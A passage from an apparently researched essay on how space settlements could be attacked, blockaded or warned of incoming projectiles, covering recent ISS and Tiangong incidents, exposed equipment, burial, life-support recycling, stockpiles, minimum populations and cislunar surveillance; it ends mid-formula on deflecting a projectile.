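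The crew has had great trouble stopping the leak. Heise's *Cosmonauts seal leak on ISS after years* reported that the pressure in the tunnel was finally stable, but then new leaks appeared. On June 5, 2026, NASA told its astronauts to wait inside a docked Dragon capsule while Russian cosmonauts attempted a larger repair (Billings, 2026, *Astronauts take shelter on the International Space Station because of air leaks*). The station was then losing about a pound of air a day. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, put off the repair and went back to using sealant (SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter*).

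Jonathan McDowell told Billings that the crew was probably in no immediate danger, because the station's air supplies could easily replace what it was losing. He worried that a small crack might suddenly grow catastrophically, though he thought this unlikely. A running tear in a dome poses the same risk.

In August, Dexter's *Российский модуль МКС больше не теряет воздух* (2026) reported that the leak had stopped and that NASA had confirmed it. In late October the head of Roscosmos denied reports that the partners had mothballed the tunnel and said that work on the leaks continued (Коммерсантъ's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026)). His deputy said that the pressure inside was 200 to 250 mm of mercury, about 30% of normal (Говорит Москва's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг данные о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026)). The deputy presumably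 meant the tunnel, since the crew uses the rest of the module.

The partners have now worked around the problem. On November 26 a Progress cargo ship docked for the first time at another Russian module, Rassvet. Cargo ships will unload elsewhere and use the port behind the leaking tunnel only when the station needs their engines to raise its orbit (Wicho, 2026, *La cápsula de carga Progress MS-36 se convierte en la primera*). So the crew could give up a compartment and keep living in the rest, but they lost normal access to a port. This workaround also took seven years of searching and sealing, during which the engineers who built the module helped and no one was making new holes in it.

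The second incident left three people without a safe way home. In November 2025, the day before the crew of China's Shenzhou-20 mission was due to leave the Tiangong space station, its commander, Chen Dong, noticed a mark on a window of the return capsule. The crew examined the mark with a 40-power microscope and saw that some cracks went all the way through the glass (David, *'Some of the cracks had penetrated through'*). The cracked pane was the outermost of three, and the two behind it were there to hold the pressure. Chinese officials concluded that a piece of space debris had most likely hit the window (Universe Today's *Chinese Astronauts Return After a Delay Imposed by Space Junk*).

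Cracked windows are not always serious. Slingshot's *Crisis Over* notes that several panes cracked on the Space Shuttle without causing the loss of a craft or crew. But a Shenzhou window may face hot gas during re-entry, and the Chinese agency decided not to take the risk. The crew flew home on November 14 in the capsule that had brought their replacements. This left the replacements without an escape craft, according to Astronomy's *Shenzhou-20 crew return to Earth, but replacement crew temporarily stranded* (2025). On November 25, about five months early, China launched an uncrewed capsule for them with food, medical supplies and equipment to repair the cracked window. The damaged capsule landed without a crew in January 2026.

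The station was never in danger, and help arrived in eleven days because a friendly launch site was a few hundred kilometres below. Jan Osburg, an engineer at RAND, told David that rescue capabilities need to be in place before something happens. Settlers at war with the power that controls Earth's launch sites would therefore need to keep spare craft and repair equipment on hand. Even a friendly rescuer would normally take months to reach Mars.

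### Equipment outside the walls

Much of the equipment that keeps residents alive is outside the pressurized rooms. An attacker who wants to disable a settlement without killing everyone might prefer to damage this equipment, especially since much of it is thin, spread out and hard to cover.

Radiators are among a settlement's most exposed parts. Almost all the electricity a settlement uses ends up as heat. On Earth, air and water carry the heat away, but on an airless body it has to leave as infrared radiation. A panel at room temperature radiates roughly 400 watts per square metre from each side. If 1,000 residents used 10 kilowatts each for life support, farming and industry, the settlement would need about 24,000 square metres of panel with one side facing the sky, an area larger than three football pitches. Hotter panels can be smaller, but they need heat pumps or machinery that runs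 hot.

A settlement that loses its radiators has to switch off most of its machines, probably within hours. If the air alone absorbed the heat, 10 kilowatts per person would warm a habitat with 200 m³ per person by 25°C in about ten minutes, but walls, water tanks and equipment would absorb much of it. Melting ice could give the settlement more time. A settlement of 1,000 people that cut its power use to a tenth would melt about 260 tonnes of ice a day.

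Solar panels have similar weaknesses. At a typical efficiency, generating 10 megawatts takes about 30,000 m² of panels in full sunlight at the Moon's distance from the Sun, and more than twice that at Mars. Near the lunar poles, a few high ridges have sunlight for most of the year, so they are obvious sites for panels and easy for an enemy to find. Elsewhere on the Moon, the night lasts two weeks. A buried nuclear reactor wouldn't need sunlight, but it produces a lot of waste heat, so it would still need large radiators on the surface.

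The large area also protects them to some extent, because a projectile that destroys 100 m² of panels leaves the rest working if valves and switches can isolate the damaged part. The pumps, pipes and cables connecting the panels are easier to bury. On the Moon, stones ejected by a single impact could cause wider damage, hitting panels hundreds of metres away. Lasers could also damage thin equipment, though their effectiveness depends on distance.

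A loss of power would not suffocate anyone immediately. Each person breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day. Without working scrubbers, the gas would take ten or eleven days to reach 3% in a habitat with 200 m³ of air per person, enough to cause headaches and laboured breathing. In a small shelter with 10 m³ per person, it would reach that level in about half a day. Settlers with stored chemicals to absorb the gas could last longer.

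Airlocks are a weak point because they must connect the inside with the surface. An attack that blocks or warps the doors can trap residents who would otherwise go out to repair a radiator. Builders can reduce this risk by putting several exits far apart and storing suits and tools beside each one.

Landing pads matter on the Moon because a lander's exhaust throws dust and stones across the area around it at high speed. A crater in the only pad could stop supplies from landing safely for a while. But pads, like runways, are poor targets for a narrow projectile, and a bulldozer could fill a crater in a few days, so an attacker would have to keep hitting them.

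Farms recover much more slowly. Many staple crops take three or four months from planting to harvest, so a greenhouse that loses its air or heat for one night leaves a gap in the food supply long after settlers have repaired the glass. Stored food is the simplest protection against that gap. Moving the farm underground protects the plants, but they then need electric light, which requires more power and more radiators on the surface.

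### Burial, compartments and spare parts

Preston and colleagues considered burial the best defence for fixed targets against kinetic weapons, and thought other kinds of armour impractical. Settlers have good reasons to bury their homes anyway, because soil also blocks cosmic radiation and evens out the extreme temperatures. The soil is free, but moving it takes a lot of work. Covering a building 100 m long and 20 m wide with 10 m of lunar soil takes at least 34,000 tonnes.

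Three metres of cover would barely stop the rod in the RAND study. Ten metres would stop it easily. That much cover would also put the roof deeper than the craters that the Apollo rocket stages made, since such craters are normally no deeper than about a fifth of their width. The shock from a direct hit of that size might still break the roof.

The energy needed for a kinetic strike rises quickly with the depth of the settlement. A common rule of thumb is that the size of a crater grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, or slightly more slowly, so a crater five times as deep takes between 100 and 200 times as much energy. An attacker who could have used a 14-tonne rocket stage would instead need an object of some 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes. No one can launch an object that heavy today. A small nuclear weapon releases a similar amount of energy, but an explosion above the surface puts only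 part of it into the ground.

An inflatable habitat buried under several metres of lunar soil could collapse on its residents if a large puncture let the air out, unless it had a rigid frame. The air inside a habitat pushes up with about 100 kilopascals, while 10 m of soil on the Moon pushes down with only about 27, because gravity there is weak. It would take about 37 m of soil to balance the air. The shell of a shallowly buried habitat therefore has to hold the air in during normal use and support the soil after a large puncture.

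Lava tubes, caves left behind by flowing lava, may offer deep cover with less digging. Spacecraft have photographed openings on the Moon and Mars that appear to lead into such caves, and some of the roofs are probably tens of metres thick. Settlers would still have to build airtight rooms inside or seal the rock, which may be full of cracks. The caves may not be near ice or steady sunlight. Their openings are easy to find from orbit, and a heavy strike could block them with fallen rock.

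Compartments limit the damage from a single hole. Suppose the million cubic metres in the earlier example were divided into 100 sealed sections. A hole of one square metre would reduce the pressure in one section to 37% of its original value in 50 seconds, compared with 83 minutes in the single hall. The 50 people in that section would be in far greater danger, but the other 4,950 would be almost unaffected if the doors closed in time. A compromise would be to give every section a small refuge with its own oxygen, close enough to reach within seconds.

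Some parts of a settlement cannot go underground. Radiators and solar panels need an open view of the sky, antennas need a clear path for their signals, and ships need somewhere to land. Telescopes that watch for attacks also have to be on the surface. Settlers could store spare panels and antennas in a tunnel, where they would survive a first strike, and crews or robots could set them up afterwards. The attacker would then have to strike again, perhaps many times, while the settlers used up their stock.

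Settlers in the asteroid belt could bury their habitats as deep as they were willing to dig. But gravity on Ceres is so weak that the weight of the soil would barely help hold the air in. Some residents might live in rotating habitats because low gravity may harm their bodies, and large rotating habitats are harder to bury.

### Centralized life support

Thick soil protects people less well if they all depend on one machine. Cockell raised this problem when writing about liberty in space. *The lethality of interplanetary warfare* (Crawford and Baxter, 2015) summarises his argument that a revolution against a tyrannical government in an early settlement would be hazardous, if not impossible, because life-support systems will have to be centralized and residents will live in confined conditions. Cockell's *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) had already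 attributed part of the danger of despotism to the way early communities must develop technically.

Relying on a single oxygen plant helps an outside enemy as well as a local dictator. A power on Earth that could threaten the plant would have leverage over every resident, wherever they were sheltering, and would have even more if it captured the plant intact.

Centralization probably has more to do with cost than physics. One large plant usually needs fewer operators and fewer kinds of spare parts than ten small ones. Small communities will find it hard to resist that saving, but the International Space Station, which normally has a crew of only seven, has separate oxygen generators in its Russian and American segments. The two segments still depend on each other, because the American one supplies most of the electricity and the Russian one does much of the work of keeping the station in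 orbit.

Several independent plants can greatly improve a settlement's odds of survival. If an attack has an even chance of disabling each of five plants, and any one of them can keep everybody alive, the chance of losing all five is about 3%. That figure is optimistic because the failures may not be independent. The plants might run the same faulty software, rely on one cooling system or need the same imported valve. An attacker could also strike again at any plant that survived.

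Backup plants are also hard to import, because landing a tonne on the Moon takes about twice as much mass in low Earth orbit as hitting it with a tonne of projectile. If one projectile can wreck a plant much heavier than itself, settlers who import every spare plant will not be able to replace plants as fast as an attacker can destroy them. They have a better chance if they can make the heavy parts, such as tanks, pipes and frames, from local metal and import only the small parts they cannot make.

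## Cutting off a settlement's supplies

Settlers who import the small parts they cannot make depend on cargo ships. A military power on Earth can stop those ships without attacking the settlement, and sometimes without using a weapon.

### Where a blockader can stop cargo

A blockader can stop cargo on Earth, in flight or on arrival. Stopping it on Earth is by far the cheapest option. A power that controls the launch sites can simply refuse to launch, which takes no weapons or spacecraft, and its only loss is the trade. It can also hold back some goods while sending others, or blame a technical fault, so settlers might not know for weeks that a blockade has begun. Settlers who want to break the blockade by force have to fire first.

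Refusing to launch supplies won't cut off a settlement if somebody else is willing to deliver them. A rival country with its own rockets might do so, unless one power controls every launch site on Earth. In that case, the settlement could only trade with other settlements. A lunar town with a propellant plant could send cargo to Mars fairly cheaply, but it would probably be short of the same chips and medicines as the settlement on Mars.

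Stopping a ship in flight is harder, unless the blockader's own controllers operate it and can leave out a course correction. An error of 1 m/s a month before arrival moves the arrival point by about 2,600 km, enough to make a ship miss Mars or enter its atmosphere too steeply. If someone else controls the ship, the blockader needs a spacecraft to intercept it. The interceptor can wreck the ship by crossing its path, but destroying a ship with a crew aboard would be an open act of war. To search the ship, the interceptor has to match its speed. A ship bound for Mars can't simply turn around, so a captor has to let it continue or send it on a long loop around the Sun.

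A blockade on arrival needs many armed craft around the Moon or Mars, within reach of the settlers' own weapons. A craft 100 km above the Moon circles it in about two hours and has any one place in view for at most 12 minutes of each orbit. Keeping watch over a settlement at the lunar pole would take about ten craft, evenly spaced in an orbit that passes over both poles. On Mars, a supply ship could land hundreds of kilometres from the settlement and wait for the settlers to drive out to it. The advantage of a blockade on arrival is that it can also stop cargo from other settlements.

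### Missed deliveries to the Moon and Mars

A Mars settlement that receives cargo at every launch window gets a delivery every 26 months, so cancelling one shipment leaves 52 months between deliveries.

The long interval also protects the settlers at first. If they have just unloaded a shipment, they may not feel a blockade for more than two years. But supplies are also slow to resume once a blockade ends. If the two sides reach an agreement just after a launch window closes, the next cargo arrives on Mars about 34 months later. The longest wait for Ceres is about 31 months.

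A blockade of Mars is a clumsy way to coerce settlers, because they have less reason to give in if surrender won't bring food for almost three years. A blockader could avoid this delay by sending the cargo on time and keeping it in orbit around Mars until they gave in, but it would then have to guard the cargo from settlers who badly needed it.

On the Moon, a blockader that keeps rockets ready can tighten or lift the blockade within days. It can hold back one shipment as a warning and send the next as a reward. This flexibility suits coercion much better, especially if the settlers are used to frequent deliveries. According to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026), the International Space Station receives cargo eight or nine times a year.

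### How long stores last

How long settlers can hold out depends on their stores, on how much they use, and on closure, the share of consumables and parts that the settlement recycles or makes itself:

days of survival = stock / (daily use × (1 − closure))

At a closure of zero, everything the settlers use comes out of the store. At 100%, the store never runs down.

*Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) gives the daily consumption figures that NASA planners use. An astronaut of average size on a planetary surface needs 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, 3.2 kg of water for drinking, food, washing and flushing, and 2.39 kg of packaged food. The table applies these figures to 1,000 people with 100 tonnes of each in store. The last column gives the stock they would need for 780 days, the interval between launch windows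 to Mars.

| | Daily use | 100 tonnes at 50% closure | 100 tonnes at 95% closure | Stock for 780 days at 95% closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.84 tonnes | 238 days | about 2,380 days | 33 tonnes |
| Water | 3.2 tonnes | 63 days | 625 days | 125 tonnes |
| Food | 2.39 tonnes | 84 days | 837 days | 93 tonnes |

At 95% closure, the settlers need about 250 tonnes of stores to get through one interval, somewhat more than all the cargo in NASA's Moon Base plan. At 50% closure, they need 2,500 tonnes. Both figures assume frugal living, with only 0.4 kg of water a day for washing and none for laundry or crops.

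The last few percentage points of closure matter most. Going from zero to 50% doubles the settlers' endurance, and so does going from 95% to 97.5%. If the settlers start with 100 tonnes of water and 95% closure, and a breakdown cuts closure to 50% after 300 days, their remaining 52 tonnes will last about 32 more days instead of the 325 they expected.

Rationing helps with some supplies more than others. People can eat less for months and wash less for longer, but they can't reduce their oxygen use by much.

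### Recycling water and air

The space station collects urine, sweat and moisture from breath and purifies them into drinking water. NASA reports that total water recovery rose from 93 or 94% to 98% after engineers added a device that extracts water from the brine left over from urine. By the endurance formula, that improvement makes a given stock of water last more than three times as long.

Oxygen is more difficult. The station makes it by splitting water into oxygen and hydrogen with electricity. The crew breathes the oxygen and exhales carbon dioxide, which still contains oxygen atoms. A Sabatier reactor recovers some of them by combining the gas with hydrogen to make water and methane:

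CO₂ + 4 H₂ → CH₄ + 2 H₂O

*Improving the Recovery of Oxygen from Carbon Dioxide* (Barta, Stanley and colleagues, 2021) explains why oxygen recovery stops at about 50%. Half of the hydrogen ends up in methane, which the station vents, and splitting water for the crew's oxygen doesn't produce enough hydrogen to process all the carbon dioxide. NASA's reactor returned to Earth in 2018 after its catalyst became contaminated. A European unit launched that year also contains a Sabatier reactor, but O'Sullivan and colleagues write that the station now vents the carbon dioxide it captures. *Reliable and Efficient Electrochemical Recovery of O2 from Metabolic CO2*, a NASA research summary, sets a minimum of 75% recovery for long missions.

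Venting carbon dioxide also uses up water. At the conversion rate in Lynch and colleagues, making 840 kg of oxygen takes 945 kg of water. A settlement of 1,000 people with the station's equipment would lose about 64 kg of water a day through imperfect recycling, and nearly 15 times as much by venting carbon dioxide. Packaged food would supply about 980 kg of water a day until the food ran out.

Better equipment exists in laboratories. Barta and colleagues describe reactors that heat methane to recover its hydrogen, and others that turn carbon dioxide into water and solid carbon. Some could in theory recover all the oxygen. But several need a steady supply of catalyst or other replaceable material, and some clog with soot. Settlers who installed these reactors could import less water, but they would have to import more replacement materials.

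Local ice would largely solve the problem. *Integrating resource utilization and bioregenerative life support systems for sustainable space exploration* describes how to heat icy soil until the water escapes as vapour, then catch the vapour on a cold surface. If the soil were 5% ice, 1,000 settlers could replace the roughly one tonne of water they lost each day by processing about 20 tonnes of soil. They would still need working diggers, heaters and pumps.

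### Farms and sealed habitats

Crops can supply both food and oxygen, and Barta and colleagues think plants could eventually provide all the oxygen on a mature base. The evidence from sealed habitats is encouraging but thin. The largest, Biosphere 2 in Arizona, kept eight people alive in the early 1990s for what Kelly and Zach Weinersmith call "two hungry years" in *A City on Mars*, excerpted in Friedemann's *Colonization of Mars & The Moon*. Microbes in its rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, so the level in the air fell from 21% to about 14% and the operators had to pump in more from outside. Settlers under blockade would have to supply that extra oxygen themselves.

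A later Chinese experiment, Yuegong-1, did better. Two crews of four took turns living in it for a total of 370 days in 2017 and 2018, and the researchers reported that it recycled about 98% of its materials. Both habitats got their electricity from outside, and their crews could have left in an emergency.

Farms may also be hard to justify before a blockade begins. *Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan*, about a private plan to settle Mars, points out that growing food requires more mass than sending it from Earth. The crops would also have raised the oxygen level in the crew's quarters too high. A small settlement trying to save money would therefore import its food, which would make the settlement easier to starve.

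### Parts, electronics, medicines and skills

Settlers with ice and a farm might keep themselves in air, water and food indefinitely if their machines kept working, so spare parts are likely to run out first. Piontek, Owens and colleagues, in *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration*, observe that equipment for Mars has to work for much longer without help from Earth, so failures are more likely. Brown and Smith, in *Integrated ECLSS Ground Testbed Development and Status for 2025*, rank the reliability of life support and the mass it requires among the largest risks of flying beyond low Earth orbit. They add that engineers can't fully study how life support fails on the space station, because the crew depends on it.

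The station's store of parts is small. Chen, Reuland and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS*, report that the crew keeps one spare fan and one spare water separator for the units that cool and dry the cabin air. The crew keeps no spare heat exchanger, because the part is large and wears out slowly enough that a replacement can be launched from Earth in time. In one module, if the cooling unit fails, the crew must also switch off the carbon dioxide remover that depends on it. These choices make sense for a station 400 km from its suppliers, but they would be dangerous under a blockade.

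Because parts fail at random, a settlement needs far more spares than the average number of failures. If a settlement had 100 different vital parts, and each failed 0.5 times on average between Mars windows, the settlers should expect about 50 failures. But they couldn't predict which parts would fail, and one part might fail several times. With one spare of each kind, they would almost certainly run out of something. For a 98% chance of not running out of any part, they would need four of each, or 400 spares in all. If the blockader then cancelled a delivery, the same 400 spares would have to last twice as long, and the chance would fall to 69%.

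Standard parts would greatly reduce the number of spares needed. If all 100 machines used the same part, about 65 spares would give the same 98% chance. A workshop that could make many different parts from one stock of metal would have a similar effect, and robots might do some of the work.

Electronics are difficult to make but easy to store. If each resident used 20 kg of them and they lasted ten years, 1,000 people would need only about two tonnes of replacements a year. A settlement could store decades of spare chips before a dispute began. But settlers may keep buying newer machines that the stored chips don't fit.

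Medicines can't be stockpiled in the same way because they expire. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that some, including ibuprofen and the antidepressant sertraline, also degrade faster in space. Vitamins A, C, B1 and B6 break down in stored food over the course of three years, and one missed delivery to Mars would leave a longer gap than that. A drug shortage would first kill the residents who depend on the missing drug, perhaps long before the settlement as a whole was in danger, and their families might press for surrender.

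A blockade would also stop people from travelling. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated a colony with four constant tasks (air, water, food and waste), each requiring two skills. Every simulated colony that started with more than 50 people stayed above the model's minimum of ten people for 28 years. But the colonies received supplies about every year and a half, so the result is weak evidence about a blockade. A blockade might also cut real settlers off from expert advice by radio. Chen and colleagues note that controllers on the ground usually manage even the release of oxygen into the space station's air.

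### The smallest self-sufficient population

A settlement that could make everything it needed would have little to fear from a blockade. Estimates of how many people that would take range from about a hundred to a million or more, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest well-known estimate of the minimum population for a Mars settlement is 110, from Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020). Salotti's reasons why the link with Earth might be cut include a conflict in which settlers declare independence. The minimum population is the smallest group with enough hours available for all the work that survival requires. Each person's share of a task shrinks as the group grows, because people can share equipment and specialize. Salotti divides the hours a lone settler would need by n^α, where n is the number of settlers and α is higher for tasks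 that are easier to share. Running an oxygen plant has an α of 0.7, so each person in a group of 100 spends about a twenty-fifth of the time a lone settler would. Farming has an α of only 0.3, so each person spends about a quarter of the time.

The answer depends heavily on how simply people are willing to live. Salotti's settlers share one dome and one life-support system and do without computers, robots and LED lamps. They make their own iron, glass, solar cells and spacesuits, and may accept living three to five fewer years to have windows, which let in radiation along with sunlight. Sharing one dome saves work but leaves the whole settlement vulnerable to a single strike.

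Salotti calls the minimum of 110 people a rough estimate, and small changes in the assumptions can alter it a lot. Salotti assumes that work can take up 31.25% of the settlers' total time, but also describes a settlement where people spend ten hours a day sleeping, eating and washing, and a quarter of the population is unproductive. That would leave about 44% for work. Using the paper's published time estimates, the lower share gives a minimum of about 250 people, and the higher share gives a little over 90. Salotti adds that 110 may be too few on the Moon, where two-week nights might force settlers to grow crops under electric light.

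Other methods give different estimates. Salotti cites a simulation of inbreeding and accidents on a voyage lasting many generations, in which a starting group of more than 98 people could reasonably survive. *Mars Colonization*, a review of the challenges of living on Mars, cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that long-term survival requires at least 5,000 people.

None of these figures covers a modern industrial economy. Elon Musk has often spoken of about a million people for a self-sustaining city on Mars, but no detailed study supports any particular number. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, imports its cars, its computers and most of its medicines. Icelanders can buy these goods cheaply, so this doesn't prove that 400,000 people couldn't make them, but it suggests how much specialized work ordinary goods require. Even a million people might not be enough. *Plan for Building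 a 1000 Person Martian Colony* (2021), a speculative design, projects another $500 billion to $1 trillion of imports as the colony grows towards that size.

Advocates and sceptics of space settlement agree that settlements would not be self-sufficient in their early decades. The Weinersmiths write that no settlement "anytime remotely soon" could survive the loss of Earth. Skran (2024), in *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, supports settlement and disputes much of their book, but still expects the first free-floating settlements to depend on outside supplies and a self-supporting civilization to take centuries.

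### Whether settlers could outlast a blockade

Settlers may need to be self-sufficient only until the blockader gives up, and blockades on Earth have often been slow or have failed. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 but lifted the blockade after eleven months because Western aircraft kept the city supplied. Germany besieged Leningrad for almost 900 days, and hundreds of thousands of people starved, but the city did not surrender.

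Nautilus, drawing on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, describes a strategy of exhaustion, which gradually erodes an enemy's industry and public will. The strategy can also wear down the side that uses it. Voters on Earth might tolerate a trade dispute but not broadcasts of children struggling to breathe. Two missed launch windows to Mars span more than four years, longer than many governments last. A dictatorship would worry less about voters, but losing the settlement's exports might still hurt it.

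West Berlin and Leningrad had advantages that settlers would lack. West Berlin's suppliers had their own airfields, and trucks reached Leningrad across a frozen lake. Neither city had to produce its own air. Settlers who relied on a greenhouse for both food and oxygen could lose both if a crop died. Machines could remove the carbon dioxide while a new crop grew, but 1,000 people would also need about 84 tonnes of oxygen for every 100 days.

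A blockader could also limit anger among voters on Earth by letting food and medicine through and holding back only machinery and chips. Nobody would starve, but the settlement would decline as its equipment wore out. Salotti says vehicles, computers and robots usually last about ten years. Settlers with a good store of parts could keep them running considerably longer.

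## Seeing an attack coming and stopping it

A power on Earth that lost patience with a blockade might attack. On the routes that need the least fuel, its projectiles would take about three days to reach the Moon and most of a year to reach Mars. Settlers could use that time to shoot the projectiles down or push them off course, but only if they detected them.

### Why spacecraft are hard to hide

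People who write about space warfare often claim, with good physical reasons, that nothing can hide in space. A large rocket engine puts about 4 gigawatts into its exhaust, as much as four nuclear reactors generate. If 1% of that escaped as light a telescope could detect, the engine would be visible from roughly 250 times as far away as a dark rock one metre wide.

A craft with everything switched off still glows in infrared, because sunlight keeps it at about 5°C at Earth's distance from the Sun. Black paint makes it reflect less light, but the craft then absorbs more and gives that off as heat. A sunshade can keep one side very cold, as on the James Webb Space Telescope, but the craft would still look warm from other directions.

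The path of a coasting object is also easy to predict once somebody has measured it. In January 2022 Bill Gray, an American who writes software for tracking asteroids, predicted that a discarded rocket stage would hit the far side of the Moon on March 4. It did, and a NASA orbiter later photographed the crater. Gray had first identified the stage as SpaceX's, then traced it to a 2014 Chinese launch, but China denied the connection. Observers therefore knew when and roughly where the stage would hit, but weren't certain who had launched it.

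The argument about engines has a gap, because an attacker's main burn would probably take place in low Earth orbit, beside a planet that reflects about a billion times as much light as the engine gives off. A telescope on Mars would probably lose the burn in Earth's glare. Missile-warning satellites avoid this problem by using infrared wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs, which makes the ground look dark. But the Earth-based power would own those satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up. From the Moon, the same rocket plume would look about a hundredth as bright as it does from that height.

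### Small objects and the Sun's glare

A projectile is much harder to find after its engine stops. By the standard formula for asteroid brightness, an object one metre wide and as dark as a typical asteroid is visible from at most about 1 million km away. Sunlight is weaker farther from the Sun, so the limit falls to about 700,000 km near Mars and 380,000 km near Ceres. These figures assume a telescope that faces the object's sunlit side and is as sensitive as Pan-STARRS, an asteroid survey in Hawaii. The range grows in proportion to width, so a ten-metre rocket stage would be visible from ten times as far. Radar does worse at long range, because an object ten times as far away returns an echo only a ten-thousandth as strong.

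Astronomers fail to spot most small asteroids before they hit Earth. Probably several dozen objects at least a metre wide hit the atmosphere every year, but by the end of 2024 astronomers had spotted a total of only eleven before they hit, the first in 2008 and none more than a day ahead. In July 2019 an asteroid perhaps 100 m wide passed about 70,000 km from Earth, and astronomers noticed it only the day before. Settlers would have an easier task in one respect, since they would know that an attack was likely to start from Earth, but an attacker could try to hide its weapons.

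An attack is hardest to detect when it comes from the direction of the Sun. In 2013, an asteroid about 20 m wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people. Nobody saw it coming because it approached from the daytime sky. NASA is building an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, to search closer to the Sun, but only to within about 45 degrees of it. A projectile on the 70-day trip to Mars described earlier would approach from within about 10 degrees of the Sun, with its unlit side towards the settlers. They could cover that gap with telescopes nearer the Sun, but they would have to build, supply and protect them.

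Watching the whole sky takes a lot of equipment. A Pan-STARRS telescope photographs about 7 square degrees at a time, and the sky covers about 41,000. At one picture a minute, a single telescope would need four days to cover it once. Thirty telescopes could do it in a little over three hours, but they would need several pictures of each area to show that a point of light is moving. Settlers could save effort by concentrating on the usual routes from Earth, but an attacker with fuel to spare could take another route.

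### Surveillance of cislunar space in 2026

The Moon is close enough for telescopes on Earth to help, yet governments know surprisingly little about what is flying near it. The US military keeps a catalogue of objects orbiting Earth. Hedrick, Dailey and Bender (2025), in *Protecting cislunar space*, write that no comparable tracking exists around the Moon or Mars. (They also list an American project from 2021 to catalogue objects at the Moon's distance, so they presumably mean that nothing comprehensive exists.)

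NASA checks for possible collisions around the Moon and Mars, but it relies on the paths that operators report for their own craft. China reports its missions at Mars but not those in lunar orbit. The NASA team is small and works mostly by email, with phone calls for emergencies. This may be enough to keep cooperative spacecraft apart, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who would not report their craft's path.

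Even in well-watched orbits, it can take time to confirm what has happened. When the communications satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, a commercial radio network detected the loss of its signals nearly 20 minutes before US Space Command confirmed the breakup with telescopes, according to Hedrick and colleagues. Listening for radio signals would be a cheap way to watch for active spacecraft, but it would miss an inert projectile, which sends none. Air & Space Magazine suggested that stealthy craft could wait at the Lagrange points, almost undetectable with ordinary tracking equipment.

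The United States is preparing to observe one of those points from nearby. Breaking Defense's *With eyes on future NASA moon base, Space Force launches cislunar acquisition* (2026) described Oracle Prime, an experimental satellite that will hover near the Lagrange point between Earth and the Moon. It will search without being told where to look, and will try to distinguish debris from the region's ten or so working satellites, which are very dim at that distance. It is designed to last two years, and will spend much of that time getting there. The launch is now due in mid-2027, after a change of launch provider, according to Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-’27* (2026).

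Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force ‘Serious’ About Planning for Cislunar Operations* reported that the US Space Force had put little planning, money or staff into cislunar space until this year. In April the service announced a Cislunar Coordination Office to plan what technology to buy and when, according to Breaking Defense. In October *AFRL Plans to Award $30M for Cislunar Operations Project* (Albon, 2026) reported a plan to give small companies 15 contracts of $2 million each for work on surveillance, communications and navigation. Cislunar space has 1,728 times the volume of the space inside geostationary orbit. Major General Stephen Purdy, who oversees advanced programmes for the Space Force, told a conference that "we really don't see what's going on in that arena".

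The Space Force is also considering sending five satellites to cislunar space by 2029 as "seed vehicles" for a possible larger network. Its notice to industry only asked what companies could provide, though Wilkins (2026), in *US Space Force Declares Far Side of the Moon a "Warfighting Domain"*, presented the plan as preparation for war. Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Begins Charting Military Presence in Cislunar Space* called the planned network the military's first in the region, meant to fill a "growing surveillance blind spot". Novelly (2026), in *U.S. officials*, reported on December 3 that a Space Command official had described the command's task as identifying threats to NASA and to companies travelling to the Moon, and denied any interest in using the lunar surface for military purposes.

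If these satellites fly, lunar residents will probably use their data, just as almost every satellite operator in Earth orbit now uses American tracking data. A hostile power that controlled the satellites could withhold the data just before an attack. It could also use them to watch the settlers' launches. Settlers who wanted reliable warning would need their own sensors, and around Mars they would have to start from almost nothing.

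### Warning times

Travel time is the most warning that settlers can have, and they get all of it only if somebody notices the departure. A friend on Earth might report a suspicious launch by radio, and the message would reach Mars in at most 22 minutes. That would not help against weapons already in orbit, which could leave without a launch. The table compares the warning time if the departure is noticed with the warning time if settlers first see a one-metre projectile at the distances given above, for the slow and fast flights from earlier sections.

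| Target | Slow flight, seen at departure | Slow flight, seen by telescope | Fast flight, seen at departure | Fast flight, seen by telescope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 3 days | up to 3 days | 8 to 9 hours | up to 8 or 9 hours |
| Mars | about 260 days | about 3 days | about 70 days | about 10 hours |
| Ceres | about 1.3 years | about 22 hours | about 175 days | about 5 hours |

So settlers on Mars may get hardly more warning than settlers on the Moon, despite the greater distance. The telescope figures are also optimistic, because a projectile on a slow flight to Mars or Ceres would be only half lit, and one on a fast flight would come out of the Sun's glare. Heavier projectiles are easier to see, and settlers on Mars might spot a ten-metre rocket stage on a slow flight a month before it arrived. This is another reason to bury a settlement so deeply that only a large object can damage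 it.

An attacker can shorten the warning by flying faster, but a projectile would arrive close behind its own light only at interstellar speeds. It would be easier to place weapons in orbit around the target before the crisis, since they could then strike within an hour. Settlers would probably know that such craft were there, but they wouldn't know when one would attack or whether a supposed survey satellite carried a weapon.

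Warning has limited value for settlers who can't intercept anything. They can move people into shelters, close the doors between compartments and bring spare equipment indoors, which might save most of the residents, but three days isn't enough time to move the radiators, the landing pad or the greenhouse. They also need to track the projectile precisely, because detecting a launch from Earth isn't enough to work out which building to evacuate.

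Long flights give the attacker an extra means of coercion. A power on Earth could announce that a projectile would arrive in 200 days and offer to steer it away if the settlers gave in.

### Pushing a projectile off course

An early push needs very little force to make an unguided object miss. Ignoring the curve of its orbit, the distance it shifts is

shift = sideways push × time left

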